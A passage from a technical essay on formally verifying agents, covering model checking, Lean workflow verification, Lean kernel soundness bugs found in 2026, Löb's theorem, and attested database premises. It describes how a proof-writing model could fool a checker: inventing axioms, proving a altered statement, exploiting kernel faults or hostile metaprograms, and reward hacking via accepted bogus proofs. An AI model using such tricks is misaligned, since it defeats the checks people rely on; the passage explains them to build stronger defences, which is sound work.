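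Verifying beliefs still finds real mistakes. Dennis and colleagues applied the model checker AJPF to satellite software that had already run in simulation and on test hardware. It found cases the tests had missed, such as a report of a broken thruster arriving after the agent had aborted its manoeuvre. The programmers then added plans to handle these cases.

Verification time rose steeply with the number of possible perceptions. With no thruster failures, AJPF explored 33 states in 10 seconds. When any of three thrusters could fail, it explored 16,609 states in an hour and 19 minutes. That run checked only a fairly weak property, that the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. To check a stronger property, that the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position despite repairable failures, Dennis and colleagues had to limit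 the failures to one thruster. Each extra yes-or-no perception can double the number of combinations at every action, so ten can produce 1,024. Dennis and colleagues call the technology "very *slow*", but Luckcuck and colleagues point out that AJPF verifies the agent offline and does not slow it in operation.

### The Isabelle framework for cognitive agents

AJPF is itself a large program, and a bug in it could make a faulty agent pass. Jensen's *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) argued that confidence in a verification tool should come from a theorem prover rather than testing. His *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022) then presented a complete framework for verifying agents written in the language GOAL.

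The framework represents an agent's mental state as a list of beliefs Σ and a list of goals. Bφ is true if Σ entails φ. Gφ, "the agent has φ as a goal", is true if some goal on the goal list entails φ and Σ does not. This makes the agent logically omniscient, but the framework covers only propositional logic, in which a program can always work out whether a belief follows.

Actions have rules of the form {φ} a {ψ}, called *Hoare triples*, meaning that if φ holds before action a, then ψ holds after it. Jensen's example agent has to fetch a block from another room. One of its triples is

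> {B in-dropzone ∧ B holding} put-down {B collect}

After putting down the block in the delivery area, the agent believes it has collected the block. From such rules Jensen proved in Isabelle that

> B in-dropzone ∧ ¬B at-block ∧ ¬B holding ∧ G collect ↦ B collect

The arrow ↦ means "leads to". If the agent believes it is in the delivery area, does not believe it is next to a block or holding one, and has the goal of collecting one, then it will eventually believe it has collected one. The proof goes through five actions: go to the room, approach the block, pick it up, return and put it down. Like the property of the rescue robot, the theorem's conclusion is about what the agent believes. It would still hold if the block slipped out of the gripper on the way back, because under the rules the agent adopts each new belief whether or not the action worked.

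Jensen also assumes that only the agent's own actions change its mental state and that each action has a predetermined result. This rules out new information arriving from a camera, whereas AJPF checks its agents against every combination of the listed perceptions. Jensen's example is also a simplified version of a real GOAL program. Jensen had earlier outlined how to translate program code into the agent logic but did not formalize the translation in Isabelle. The choice is therefore between a large unverified tool that checks the program the agent will run and a small trusted kernel that checks a description of a program. For the hospital, AJPF's approach is probably more useful at present, because a mistake in the robot's own program is more likely than a bug in AJPF that happens to hide that mistake.

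The framework is about 2,400 lines long, and Isabelle loads it in a few seconds. The five-action example adds another 1,100 lines and takes about a minute to load, which Jensen expects to reduce. Jensen calls the manual proofs tedious. The framework does not yet cover multiple agents that communicate with each other.

### Verifying the workflow around a language model

Many agents built on language models follow a *workflow* rather than a plan with explicit beliefs. A workflow is a graph of steps, most of which are instructions in ordinary language for the model to carry out. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies the workflow in Lean and treats the model as a component that carries out each step as instructed. The system has three layers.

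The *structural* layer checks that every step is reachable and that each variable is available when a step reads it. In one faulty workflow, four parallel searches saved their results, but no step passed them to the rest of the workflow, so the merging step had nothing to read.

The *semantic* layer gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, which a language model writes from the instructions. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish what later ones require. This check caught a step that expected "passages", each with a quotation and a page number, from a step that produced "snippets", each with a text and a source. Some conditions, such as "is valid JSON", have an exact definition in Lean. For those without a clear definition, Lean checks only that the variable exists, and the system keeps a description in words for a language model to judge later. For example, if a step in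 a hospital workflow extracted conditions from the instruction sheet, Lean could confirm that the result is a list, but not that it includes the exception about beds.

The *trajectory* layer examines the record of an actual run to find the step that went wrong. Lean evaluates the exact conditions, Python programs test, for example, whether a web address works, and a language model judges the rest.

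The semantic layer depends on an assumption that Wang and colleagues call *LLMExec*. Write Π for the state before a step and Π′ for the state after it:

> for every step and every Π that meets the step's precondition, the model *can* produce a Π′ that meets its postcondition

The assumption requires only that the model can meet the postcondition, so a model that meets it once in a thousand attempts satisfies the assumption. A proof that uses this assumption therefore shows only that a successful run is possible. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step workflow would succeed about 60% of the time. The trajectory layer exists because the model can fail to meet the postcondition on any given run.

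Wang and colleagues tested whether workflows that pass the semantic check solve more problems. Claude Opus 4.6 generated candidate workflows and their formal conditions. For each of two benchmarks, the researchers randomly chose three workflows that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five other language models. The first benchmark was 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, which involve repairing real software, and the second was 100 multiple-choice questions from ELAIP-Bench about AI papers.

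| Average success rate | Passed the check | Failed the check | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 (10.0 to 19.6) |
| Questions about papers | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 (5.7 to 13.1) |

With three workflows on each side, some of the difference may come from the particular workflows chosen. Some of the check's rules also reflect opinions about good design. Of the 40 workflows for questions about papers, 21 failed the full check, but only 8 failed without the rules that apply to a workflow as a whole. One such rule forbids letting the verdict on one answer option influence the next. The rule is sensible, but breaking it does not make the reasoning invalid, and Wang and colleagues say that a failing workflow may still produce correct answers.

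Two smaller tests suggest that the check finds real defects. When the researchers repaired a failing software workflow so that later steps could see the earlier conversation, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems (62%), up from 26 (52%). They also asked GPT-5.5 to score the six software workflows. It gave 2, 0 and 8 to those that had passed the check and 4, 5 and 8 to those that had failed, so the failing workflows scored higher on average.

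Wang and colleagues also built LeanEvolve, which uses the diagnosis of a failed run to rewrite the workflow and then tries the same problem again. It raised the average on software repairs from 58.3% to 65.7%, but the agents also got another attempt and could use feedback from the software's tests, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Lean. The comparison on questions about papers is fairer. Across 20 initially failed cases per model, rewriting with the formal diagnosis solved about 22% and rewriting by a language model without it solved about 15%, a difference of one or two cases per model.

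### Finding conclusions, finding them in time and acting on them

A reasoner that always returns "no" satisfies the soundness guarantee, because it never wrongly returns "yes", but a robot that used it would never go through the door. Engineers therefore also need completeness, meaning that reasoner(Γ, φ) = yes whenever Γ ⊨ φ. They can prove that the solver the robot uses at the door is complete if it has enough time and memory. Nobody can prove anything comparable for a language model, so the hospital would have to measure how often the model finds a proof in realistic cases. Even a complete reasoner evaluates only the queries that the agent sends it, so the robot could correctly prove that its order is current without ever checking whether staff are moving a bed.

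Proving that an agent meets a deadline also takes separate work. The "eventually" in Dennis and colleagues' properties sets no time limit, and neither does Jensen's "leads to", which assumes that every possible action is repeatedly given a chance to run. *Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Rakib, 2011) developed ways to verify how much time, memory and communication agents need to reach a goal. Using a language model makes the time harder to bound, and the survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) lists the models' delay as a possible problem for BDI agents that must act in real time.

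The corridor can also change while the model is writing its proof. If the camera shows an empty corridor and the model then takes twenty seconds to write a valid proof, a patient may have walked in by the time it finishes. The robot should therefore read the camera again just before it moves. It also needs a safe action for when no proof arrives. It can wait at the door, but if it is already in the corridor and staff are pushing a bed towards it, waiting may be dangerous. Engineers have to work out a manoeuvre for that case in advance.

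Finally, an agent can reach a valid conclusion and act against it. Soundness covers only the conclusions, so the connection to actions needs its own proof. Dennis and colleagues provide one for a car's cruise control:

> □(A_car accelerate → B_car safe)

A_car means that the car's last action was the one named, so the property is that the car accelerates only when it believes it is at a safe distance. The belief `safe` comes from a formula that Loos and colleagues had proved collision-free in earlier work. The property would still hold if a programmer miscopied the formula, leaving out the distance covered at the current speed during the reaction time (30 metres at 30 metres per second with a one-second delay). The property also covers only the command to accelerate, not what the engine and brakes then do.

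A language model could prove that the robot is not allowed to enter and then send the command to drive anyway. The Lean function `enter` would prevent this by requiring a proof that the conditions for entry hold, as long as the model has no other way to reach the motors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several projects that control what such agents do, including AgentSpec and VeriGuard. AgentSpec enforces rules while the agent runs. VeriGuard uses an SMT solver to verify policies for individual actions, according to Wang and colleagues. Such a gate can only block an action. If the robot has proved that it must move out of the way of a bed but its model issues no command, the gate has nothing to block and the robot stays where it is.

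## Making sure the proof checker itself is right

If a language model writes the hospital robot's proofs and Lean checks them, the hospital has to trust Lean but not the model. During 2026, several people found ways to make Lean accept proofs of false statements. Such an error can easily go unnoticed, because `MayEnter` is true on most of the robot's trips, and on those trips a bogus proof of it has the same result as a real one.

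### What an accepted proof depends on

When Lean accepts `enter_now`, the conditional guarantee holds only if Lean's logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion and the kernel applies the rules of that logic correctly. The kernel is a compiled C++ program, so the compiler that built it, the libraries it calls and the hardware it runs on must also work correctly.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes two faults in these lower layers. The first is in GMP, a library for whole numbers too large for a processor's ordinary arithmetic. Versions older than 6.3.0 can make Lean's results unsound in rare cases, and Lean now refuses by default to build with them. The release also repaired a fault in Lean's runtime, which counts how many places in a program still use each object in memory. This count could overflow, which made a proof of `False` possible on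 a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

Axioms also belong to the trusted base. Most mathematics in Lean relies on three standard ones, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. The robot's software adds `rule`, `camera`, `instructions` and `database`. Some tactics add axioms too. For example, `native_decide` compiles a program, runs it and asserts the result as an axiom, so the guarantee depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Trail of Bits used it to produce a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. For an extreme input, the compiled version of a string function returned a different result from the function's logical definition. The kernel had made no mistake, and the axiom list showed an extra entry with `native_decide` in its name. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later.

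Finally, the check's reliability depends on where it runs. A Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, which are programs that run while Lean processes the file. Lean cannot ban them outright because tactics are metaprograms. But they run in the same process as the kernel, and a malicious one can interfere with the kernel's memory or with the messages Lean displays. A success message produced while Lean processes the file is therefore weak evidence if the file's author might cheat.

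### Five checks for a proof from an untrusted author

Before the hospital relies on a proof from a language model, its software should confirm, in this order, that:

1. the proof contains no `sorry`, which is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof;
2. the theorem depends only on axioms that the engineers have permitted;
3. the theorem's statement is the one they asked for;
4. a kernel in a separate process accepts the proof;
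5. a second, independently written kernel accepts it too.

Lean compiles a file that contains `sorry` and merely prints a warning:

```lean
theorem always_enter (MayEnter : Prop) : MayEnter := sorry

#print axioms always_enter
-- 'always_enter' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The axiom `sorryAx` proves anything. Because `#print axioms` follows dependencies, it also reveals a placeholder in another file that the theorem uses.

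For the second check, engineers must fix a list of permitted axioms in advance. A model that cannot prove `MayEnter` could write `axiom shortcut : MayEnter` and cite it. The kernel would accept the proof, but the second check would reject it because `shortcut` is not on the list.

A model could also prove a different theorem under the right name, perhaps by adding a hypothesis that makes the proof easier or by redefining `Clear` so that it always holds. To rule this out, the engineers can keep the statement in a file the model cannot edit and have a program compare it with what the model proved. The comparison cannot show whether the engineers' statement expresses the hospital's rule.

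The results of these three checks are unreliable if hostile code ran in the process that produced them. For the fourth check, the software therefore exports the definitions, statements and proofs to a file that contains only data, not programs. A fresh process reads this file, compares the axioms and the statement again, and runs the kernel. Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs whose authors may be dishonest. The fifth check passes the same export to another kernel, such as nanoda, a Lean kernel written in Rust.

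### The faults of 2026

The year's faults show why each check is needed. Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had failed to reject one kind of definition containing variables that were never introduced. This fault did not affect Comparator, and according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, a metaprogram could exploit it only from inside the kernel's own process, where such a program already had cruder ways to bypass the kernel's checks.

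Another fault became public days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and triples it and adds 1 when it is odd. Nobody knows whether this is true, so the conclusion alone did not show that the disproof was invalid. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

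The fault lay in how the kernel handled *inductive types*, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. For example, each natural number is either zero or the successor of another. In a *nested* inductive type, members may contain lists or other collections of members, as when a floor plan consists of a room and a list of smaller floor plans. For some nested types, the kernel did not check all the arguments. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warns that this fault could get past comparator too.

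Nanoda did check those arguments, but it had an unrelated fault. According to the Lean developers' post-mortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bogus proof was built so that an older nanoda accepted the part Lean's kernel ignored. Nanoda's maintainers had fixed their fault a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

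They then went through the rest of the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve changes, five of which fixed definite soundness faults, including the two from July. Two of the five affected users of comparator who had no external checker. In September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove `False` that he had found using the company's internal models.

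| Fault | Repair | What would have caught a bogus proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unintroduced variables in a definition (July) | The kernel rejects them | A separate process |
| Unchecked arguments in nested inductive types (July) | The kernel checks them | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Equality tests whose result depended on earlier tests (September) | The kernel stores each result separately | Nanoda |
| A missing check on whether a type is a statement (September) | The kernel rejects the unclear cases | Probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
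| Overflow of a memory counter (September) | The runtime freezes the counter | A kernel that does not use Lean's runtime |
| Compiled code that disagreed with its definition (Trail of Bits) | The two now agree | The axiom list |

No single check covers every row of the table. The three faults that Selsam reported require deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten a mathematician who checks only their own honest work. A robot whose proofs come from a language model is more exposed, even if the model has no hostile intent. If developers train the model by rewarding every proof that the checker accepts, they also reward any proof that passes because of a fault in the checker. People used language models to find nearly all the faults in the table, so a proof-writing model may be able to find another.

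The hospital can reduce the risk by restricting what the model can submit. The robot's proofs at the door need no new types, definitions or metaprograms, so engineers can declare everything else in advance and let the model supply only the final expression, such as `rule (And.intro camera (And.intro instructions database))`. A program that rejects any other input would let far less unusual input reach the kernel. The model's expressions could still trigger a bug in how the kernel compares expressions, but they would be short and familiar.

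### Many kernels or a smaller kernel

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and its other developers rely heavily on independent kernels. After the Collatz disproof, the non-profit that develops Lean promised to invest in more of them and in more testing. The argument for independent kernels is that a valid proof remains valid whichever program checks it, so if two programmers implement the rules separately, a mistake by one usually appears as a disagreement between their programs. The post-mortem that skybrian quotes makes this argument even about the Collatz file, because getting it past both kernels took two unrelated faults. It adds that users need current versions of both.

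Checking a proof with two kernels protects better against accidents than against attacks. If each kernel misses one accidental error in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will miss about one in a million. But a person or model searching for a bogus proof can look for one that exploits faults in both, as happened in July. Kernels can also share a fault. One of September's bogus proofs passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, and July's fault in nested types also affected Lean4Lean, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's.

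The Collatz episode led Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, to ask why a kernel should do so much. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he concedes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle as well. But in Isabelle/HOL, a program outside the kernel constructs each inductive type from simpler definitions and then proves its properties through the kernel. If that program had a bug like the one in Lean's nested types, the kernel would reject its proofs and the user would get an error message instead of a false theorem.

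The history of Lean supports him. Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that nobody had found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's developers extended the kernel with large-number arithmetic, nested inductive types and direct access to structure fields, largely for speed. All three extensions appear in the 2026 record: arithmetic in the GMP bugs, nested types in July's bug, and field access in September's missing check.

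However, moving inductive types out of Lean's kernel and constructing them from simpler parts can lose some of the computations the kernel needs, or make them slow. The kernel uses these computations to compare types such as `Order (3 + 4)` and `Order 7`. Lean's developers have made a smaller change with the same aim. Since version 4.34.0, the kernel type-checks the rules it generates for each inductive type instead of assuming they are right.

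The two approaches also help each other, because a small kernel is easier to reimplement. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean proof checkers, listed 36 of them at the end of November 2026. Most are written in conventional languages such as Rust, but one is in COBOL, one in x86 assembly and one in the typesetting language TeX. The Arena runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, and a checker may decline a test that uses features it does not support. Of the 36 checkers, 27 had accepted none of the invalid proofs, and the other nine had accepted between one and six each. The official kernel passed every test and needed 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The fastest checker, nano-lean, took 63 seconds.

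These figures overstate the protection somewhat. Several checkers are variants of one another, so there are fewer than 36 independent implementations. The invalid proofs also test only for faults that somebody has already thought of, so a clean score is good evidence that a checker is free of those faults but weak evidence that it is free of new ones. Speed, at least, is not an obstacle for the robot, since the official kernel finishes the smallest of the Arena's performance tests in about 0.03 seconds of processor time.

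### Checkers with proofs of their own

Testing and independent kernels make faults less likely, but neither can show that none remain. A proof about the checker could show this. Carneiro wrote the checker Lean4Lean in Lean because Lean can express theorems about programs written in it. It was the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. In the Arena, it rejects all 97 invalid proofs but also 7 of the 150 valid ones. It takes about 20% longer than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

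The proof that Lean4Lean is correct is unfinished. Carneiro has proved parts of the checker correct, but the 2024 paper left important facts about Lean's logic as conjectures. One is that every expression has only one type, apart from types that the logic counts as equal. Carneiro published a proof of this in earlier work but later found an error in it. The earlier proof that Lean's logic is consistent can be repaired without this conjecture, but the proof that the checker is correct needs it in some form.

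A joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, which IT之家 reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), says that two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Neither accepts any of the Arena's invalid proofs, though both decline three of them, along with six valid ones. Declining unfamiliar input is usually the right behaviour for a safety check.

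Even with these proofs, part of the trusted base remains. Con-leche is written in Lean, so proving its code correct would not rule out a fault in the Lean runtime, such as September's memory counter fault. It therefore makes sense to also run con-ron, which is written in Rust.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians' confidence in a famous result came to depend almost entirely on proof checkers. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of it he had found with the company's model Claude. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he released about 17 million lines of Lean code because a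 printed proof would have been too long for any person to check.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after running checks close to the five above. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed. The communities put this statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same export. Several kernels then checked the export separately, so that any hostile code in the original files could not interfere.

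Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks. The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the checkers nanoda and con-leche both accepted the complete export, unwire.hk reports in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Lean4Lean accepted all 175,187 modules of the library, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). As of 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted every module separately but was still rechecking the complete export.

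This is much better evidence than the Collatz disproof had. A bogus proof would have had to exploit faults in the official kernel, in nanoda and in checkers with correctness proofs, all with a single export. But no mathematician has confirmed the result by following the argument. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution.

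An engineer can read the robot's proof in a minute, so the hospital depends less on its checkers than the mathematicians do. It depends far more on its axioms, above all `camera`.

### Why consistency needs a stronger theory

The phrase "relative to set theory" in the description of con-leche points to a limit that better engineering cannot remove. Proving that a logic's rules never lead to a contradiction requires a theory stronger than the logic itself. This is easy to confuse with proving that the checker accepts only what those rules allow. Nothing in principle prevents proving the checker correct in this sense inside the same logic, since its correctness is an ordinary statement about a program.

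For Lean, the stronger theory is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with extra axioms about *inaccessible cardinals*. These are infinite sizes so large that the sets below one of them satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Carneiro had earlier shown that Lean's logic is consistent if, for every number n, ZFC is consistent with the existence of n inaccessible cardinals. Few set theorists expect a contradiction in these theories, but nobody has proved from weaker assumptions that there is none.

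Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. The theorem follows from a more general result by Martin Löb, which is more relevant to an agent that reasons about its own proofs.

Write Pr(φ) for the arithmetical statement that S has a proof of φ. Arithmetic can express this because a proof is a finite text, and a number can encode a text. Three facts about Pr hold for the systems in question:

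> **D1:** if S proves φ, then S proves Pr(φ)
>
> **D2:** S proves Pr(φ → ψ) → (Pr(φ) → Pr(ψ))
>
> **D3:** S proves Pr(φ) → Pr(Pr(φ))

They resemble the principles for the belief operator B. D1 corresponds to necessitation, D2 to axiom K, and D3 to the axiom that an agent who believes something believes that it does. Löb's theorem is then:

> If S proves Pr(φ) → φ, then S proves φ.

In other words, S can prove "if I have a proof of φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. The proof uses a statement ψ that refers to its own provability. By a standard construction of Gödel's, there is a ψ for which S proves

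> ψ ↔ (Pr(ψ) → φ)

Suppose that S proves Pr(φ) → φ. Then S also proves each of the following:

1. ψ → (Pr(ψ) → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. Pr(ψ → (Pr(ψ) → φ)), by D1.
3. Pr(ψ) → Pr(Pr(ψ) → φ), by D2.
4. Pr(ψ) → (Pr(Pr(ψ)) → Pr(φ)), by D2 again.
5. Pr(ψ) → Pr(φ), because D3 supplies Pr(Pr(ψ)) whenever Pr(ψ) holds.
6. Pr(ψ) → φ, from step 5 and the supposition.
7. ψ, from step 6 and the other half of the equivalence.
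8. Pr(ψ), by D1.
9. φ, from steps 6 and 8.

Gödel's theorem is the case in which φ is `False`. Saying that S is consistent means that it has no proof of `False`, which is the statement Pr(`False`) → `False`. If S proved this statement, by Löb's theorem it would prove `False`, so it would be inconsistent.

For the robot, let S be its logic before the camera has supplied any premise, and let φ be `Clear`. S cannot prove Pr(`Clear`) → `Clear`, which is an instance of the seemingly harmless principle that whatever S proves is true. If it could, it could also prove that the corridor is clear without any input from the camera, which it cannot do.

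The robot can still use its proofs. Once it has a proof of `MayEnter`, it can assert `MayEnter` without the general principle. The difficulty arises when the robot has to approve proofs it has not seen. Suppose its software may install a new reasoning program only after proving it safe. The new program will act on whatever it proves in S, and nobody can list all those proofs in advance. The obvious safety argument is that anything the new program proves will be true, but S cannot establish this. The old program could approve a successor with a weaker logic, but then each replacement could prove less than the one before.

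### Reflection in higher-order logic

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar gave a partial answer in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). In HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, they obtained a *reflection principle*, a rule of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". Löb's theorem prevented them from proving such a rule from the axioms of higher-order logic alone, so they also assumed that a certain large cardinal exists.

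With this assumption, they constructed a model of higher-order logic inside higher-order logic. A model gives every formula a meaning, and whatever the logic proves is true in the model. One must still show that φ means the same in the model as outside it, since a formula about corridors might otherwise be true only of objects in the model. Fallenstein and Kumar's program produces a proof that the two meanings agree. So if φ is provable, it is true in the model, and because the meanings agree, φ itself follows.

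The rule covers proofs in ordinary higher-order logic but not proofs that use the new assumption. An agent that has the assumption can therefore trust a successor that reasons without it, but not an exact copy of itself. To handle systems that replace themselves, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and used *model polymorphism*, a technique that lets the same statement refer to different models in the hierarchy. Trust still passes from a stronger assumption to a weaker one, and the assumption at the top remains unproved.

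So far, this theoretical limit has caused much less trouble than ordinary programming mistakes. The post-mortem on the Collatz disproof attributes it to an implementation error, not a gap in Lean's underlying theory. A hospital running Lean 4.32.1 at the end of July 2026 needed a new kernel quickly, and its engineers could choose one based on tests, release notes and agreement between independent checkers. If the robot had been allowed to install only a kernel whose logic it could prove consistent within that same logic, it would have had to keep the faulty one.

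## Taking premises from databases and tools

The robot's `database` premise, that its delivery order is current, is easier to justify than `camera` or `instructions`. A program can query the order table, and repeating the query on the same data gives the same result. But the table contains only text, such as "open" in a "status" column, while the robot needs a claim about what a ward wants delivered, so somebody has to decide what the text means. EG-VAR, Ren's system for answering questions about data tables, keeps that decision separate from the query.

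### From a stored value to a claim about the ward

One of the questions EG-VAR answers is "Which crater has the largest diameter?" It proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes the question as a formal goal, which is to find a name and a number, with evidence that the crater of that name has the largest diameter and that the number is its diameter.
2. The model requests a query from a fixed list, in this case "find the row with the largest value in the diameter column".
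3. An ordinary program, the *runtime*, runs the query and enters the result in a Lean file as axioms. They state that a certain row has the largest value, 78, and that the row's name cell contains "cleopatra".
4. The runtime adds a *lift*, a rule that leads from facts about cells to a claim about the world. This one assumes that the name column identifies the craters.
5. The model writes a proof that applies the lift to the axioms.
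6. If Lean accepts the proof, the system publishes "cleopatra" with the label VERIFIED. Otherwise the model tries again, and the system abstains when the attempts run out.

An axiom that records what a tool returned is an *attested premise*. For the robot's order, a stripped-down version of the scheme looks like this:

```lean
inductive Grade where
  | speculative | plausible | supported | verified

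axiom Claim : Type
axiom Evidence : Grade → Claim → Prop
axiom Stored : (order : Nat) → (column value : String) → (time : Nat) → Claim
axiom Stands : (order time : Nat) → Claim

-- approved in advance for the order table
axiom lift_status (order time : Nat) :
    Evidence .verified (Stored order "status" "open" time) →
    Evidence .verified (Stands order time)

-- added by the runtime after the query
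axiom obs0 : Evidence .verified (Stored 4127 "status" "open" 617)

-- the last line is the model's proof
theorem order_stands : Evidence .verified (Stands 4127 617) :=
  lift_status 4127 617 obs0
```

`Stored` describes what is in the table, and `Stands` describes what the ward wants. The number 617 is 10:17 in minutes after midnight. The model cannot add axioms, so if it tried to prove that order 4128 stands, Lean would reject the proof because there would be no observation to support it.

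The fixed list of queries also matters because a model that wrote its own queries in SQL, the usual language for databases, might retrieve a correct answer to a different question. *SeQLean* (2026) offers a partial remedy by trying to prove in Lean that two SQL queries are equivalent, or to find a counterexample. Engineers could use such a tool to compare the model's query with one they have approved.

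Lifts take more work than queries. Ren needed 63 for one table of country populations. Claude Sonnet drafted the lifts for all the tables, GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and Lean confirmed that they were well formed. Ren looked at acceptance rates and recurring faults but edited no individual entry. So although the query involves no learned component, its interpretation came from two language models. A hospital needs only a few lifts for its order table, and an engineer and a nurse could read them all. The nurse might know that wards also use "open" for orders that still await a pharmacist's approval, in which case `lift_status` would be wrong, but Lean would still accept the proof.

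### Evidence grades

EG-VAR grades evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative. A grade can be lowered, but no general rule allows it to be raised, so a conclusion cannot have a higher grade than its weakest premise. A language model's own guess can be graded only as plausible or speculative. A stored value can be downgraded because it is old or because sources conflict. The hospital could therefore treat a twenty-minute-old copy of the order table as supported evidence and require verified evidence before the robot enters.

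Keeping grades from rising depends partly on how the lifts are written. Ren describes a rule called `mkVerified` as the only source of verified evidence, but the paper's lifts are axioms that also return verified evidence. A careless author could write a lift that takes plausible evidence and returns verified evidence, so auditors have to check for this. Grades also do not measure probability. A conclusion drawn from ten supported premises gets the same grade as one from a single supported premise, though it has more ways to be false. Ren's experiments used single, unchanging tables, so they did not test downgrading for age or conflict.

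This scheme distinguishes evidence for a claim from a Lean proof of it. If the table listed an order as both open and cancelled, the robot would have evidence for both claims, but Lean could not derive `False` from that evidence. However, the robot's theorem `may_enter` requires a proof of `Current`, not evidence for it. Engineers must either rewrite the theorem in terms of evidence or add an axiom that turns verified evidence into `Current`, but the axiom would let contradictions in the data into the logic.

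### What EG-VAR's theorems establish

Ren proves two theorems about the system, which in plain words are:

If EG-VAR labels an answer VERIFIED and the answer's Lean file passes an audit of the axioms, then every observation used in the proof comes from a tool call that the runtime made. Every other axiom belongs to EG-VAR's fixed library, Lean's three standard axioms or the table's approved lifts. Lean's kernel also type-checks every step in an accepted proof under the declared axioms, which rules out deductive errors.

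Both theorems assume that the kernel, the library, the runtime and the lifts are correct, and neither covers a misstated goal or corrupt data. The theorem about unsupported outputs assumes much of what it concludes, because the audit passes only files whose axioms belong to the listed groups. The proof then has to show only that the runtime never writes an observation without a successful tool call. Ren checks every place in the Python code that writes an axiom and confirms the list with a text search. This is a careful review of one version of an unverified program, and engineers would have to repeat it after changing the code. The theorem about deductive errors adds very little, since an "accepted step" is defined as a step in a proof that the kernel has accepted.

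A second paper on the system, *EG-VAR*, divides verified but wrong outputs into attestation gaps, deduction gaps and formalizer mistakes. It counts an output as wrong when it disagrees with the intended reading of the source, so a correct reading of a false table does not count as wrong.

The checking procedure could be stricter. One of Ren's printed proofs combines four queries about the Spanish Inquisition and finishes the arithmetic with `native_decide`. This adds an axiom outside the permitted groups, so the audit should reject the proof. EG-VAR also determines success from the exit status of the process that ran the model's tactics, without separately checking an exported proof.

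### Results with the goal supplied

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions about 120 tables from the TableBench benchmark. The language-model pipeline had written a formal goal for each question in advance, so the model only had to choose queries and write the proof. A single piece of evidence was enough for 88% of the questions. Ren also overwrote one or two cells in some tables to contradict well-known facts, with large changes for 20 questions and small ones for 20, and counted the answers that followed the altered table.

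| Method | Correct, unaltered tables (Sonnet) | Followed the table, large changes (Sonnet / Haiku) | Followed the table, small changes (Sonnet / Haiku) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table in the prompt, no tools | 107 of 120 | 16 / 15 of 20 | 10 / 8 of 20 |
| All tools | 113 of 120 | 16 / 20 of 20 | 18 / 20 of 20 |
| Approved queries only | 114 of 120 | 16 / 20 of 20 | 18 / 20 of 20 |
| EG-VAR, goal supplied | 120 of 120 | 20 / 20 of 20 | 20 / 20 of 20 |

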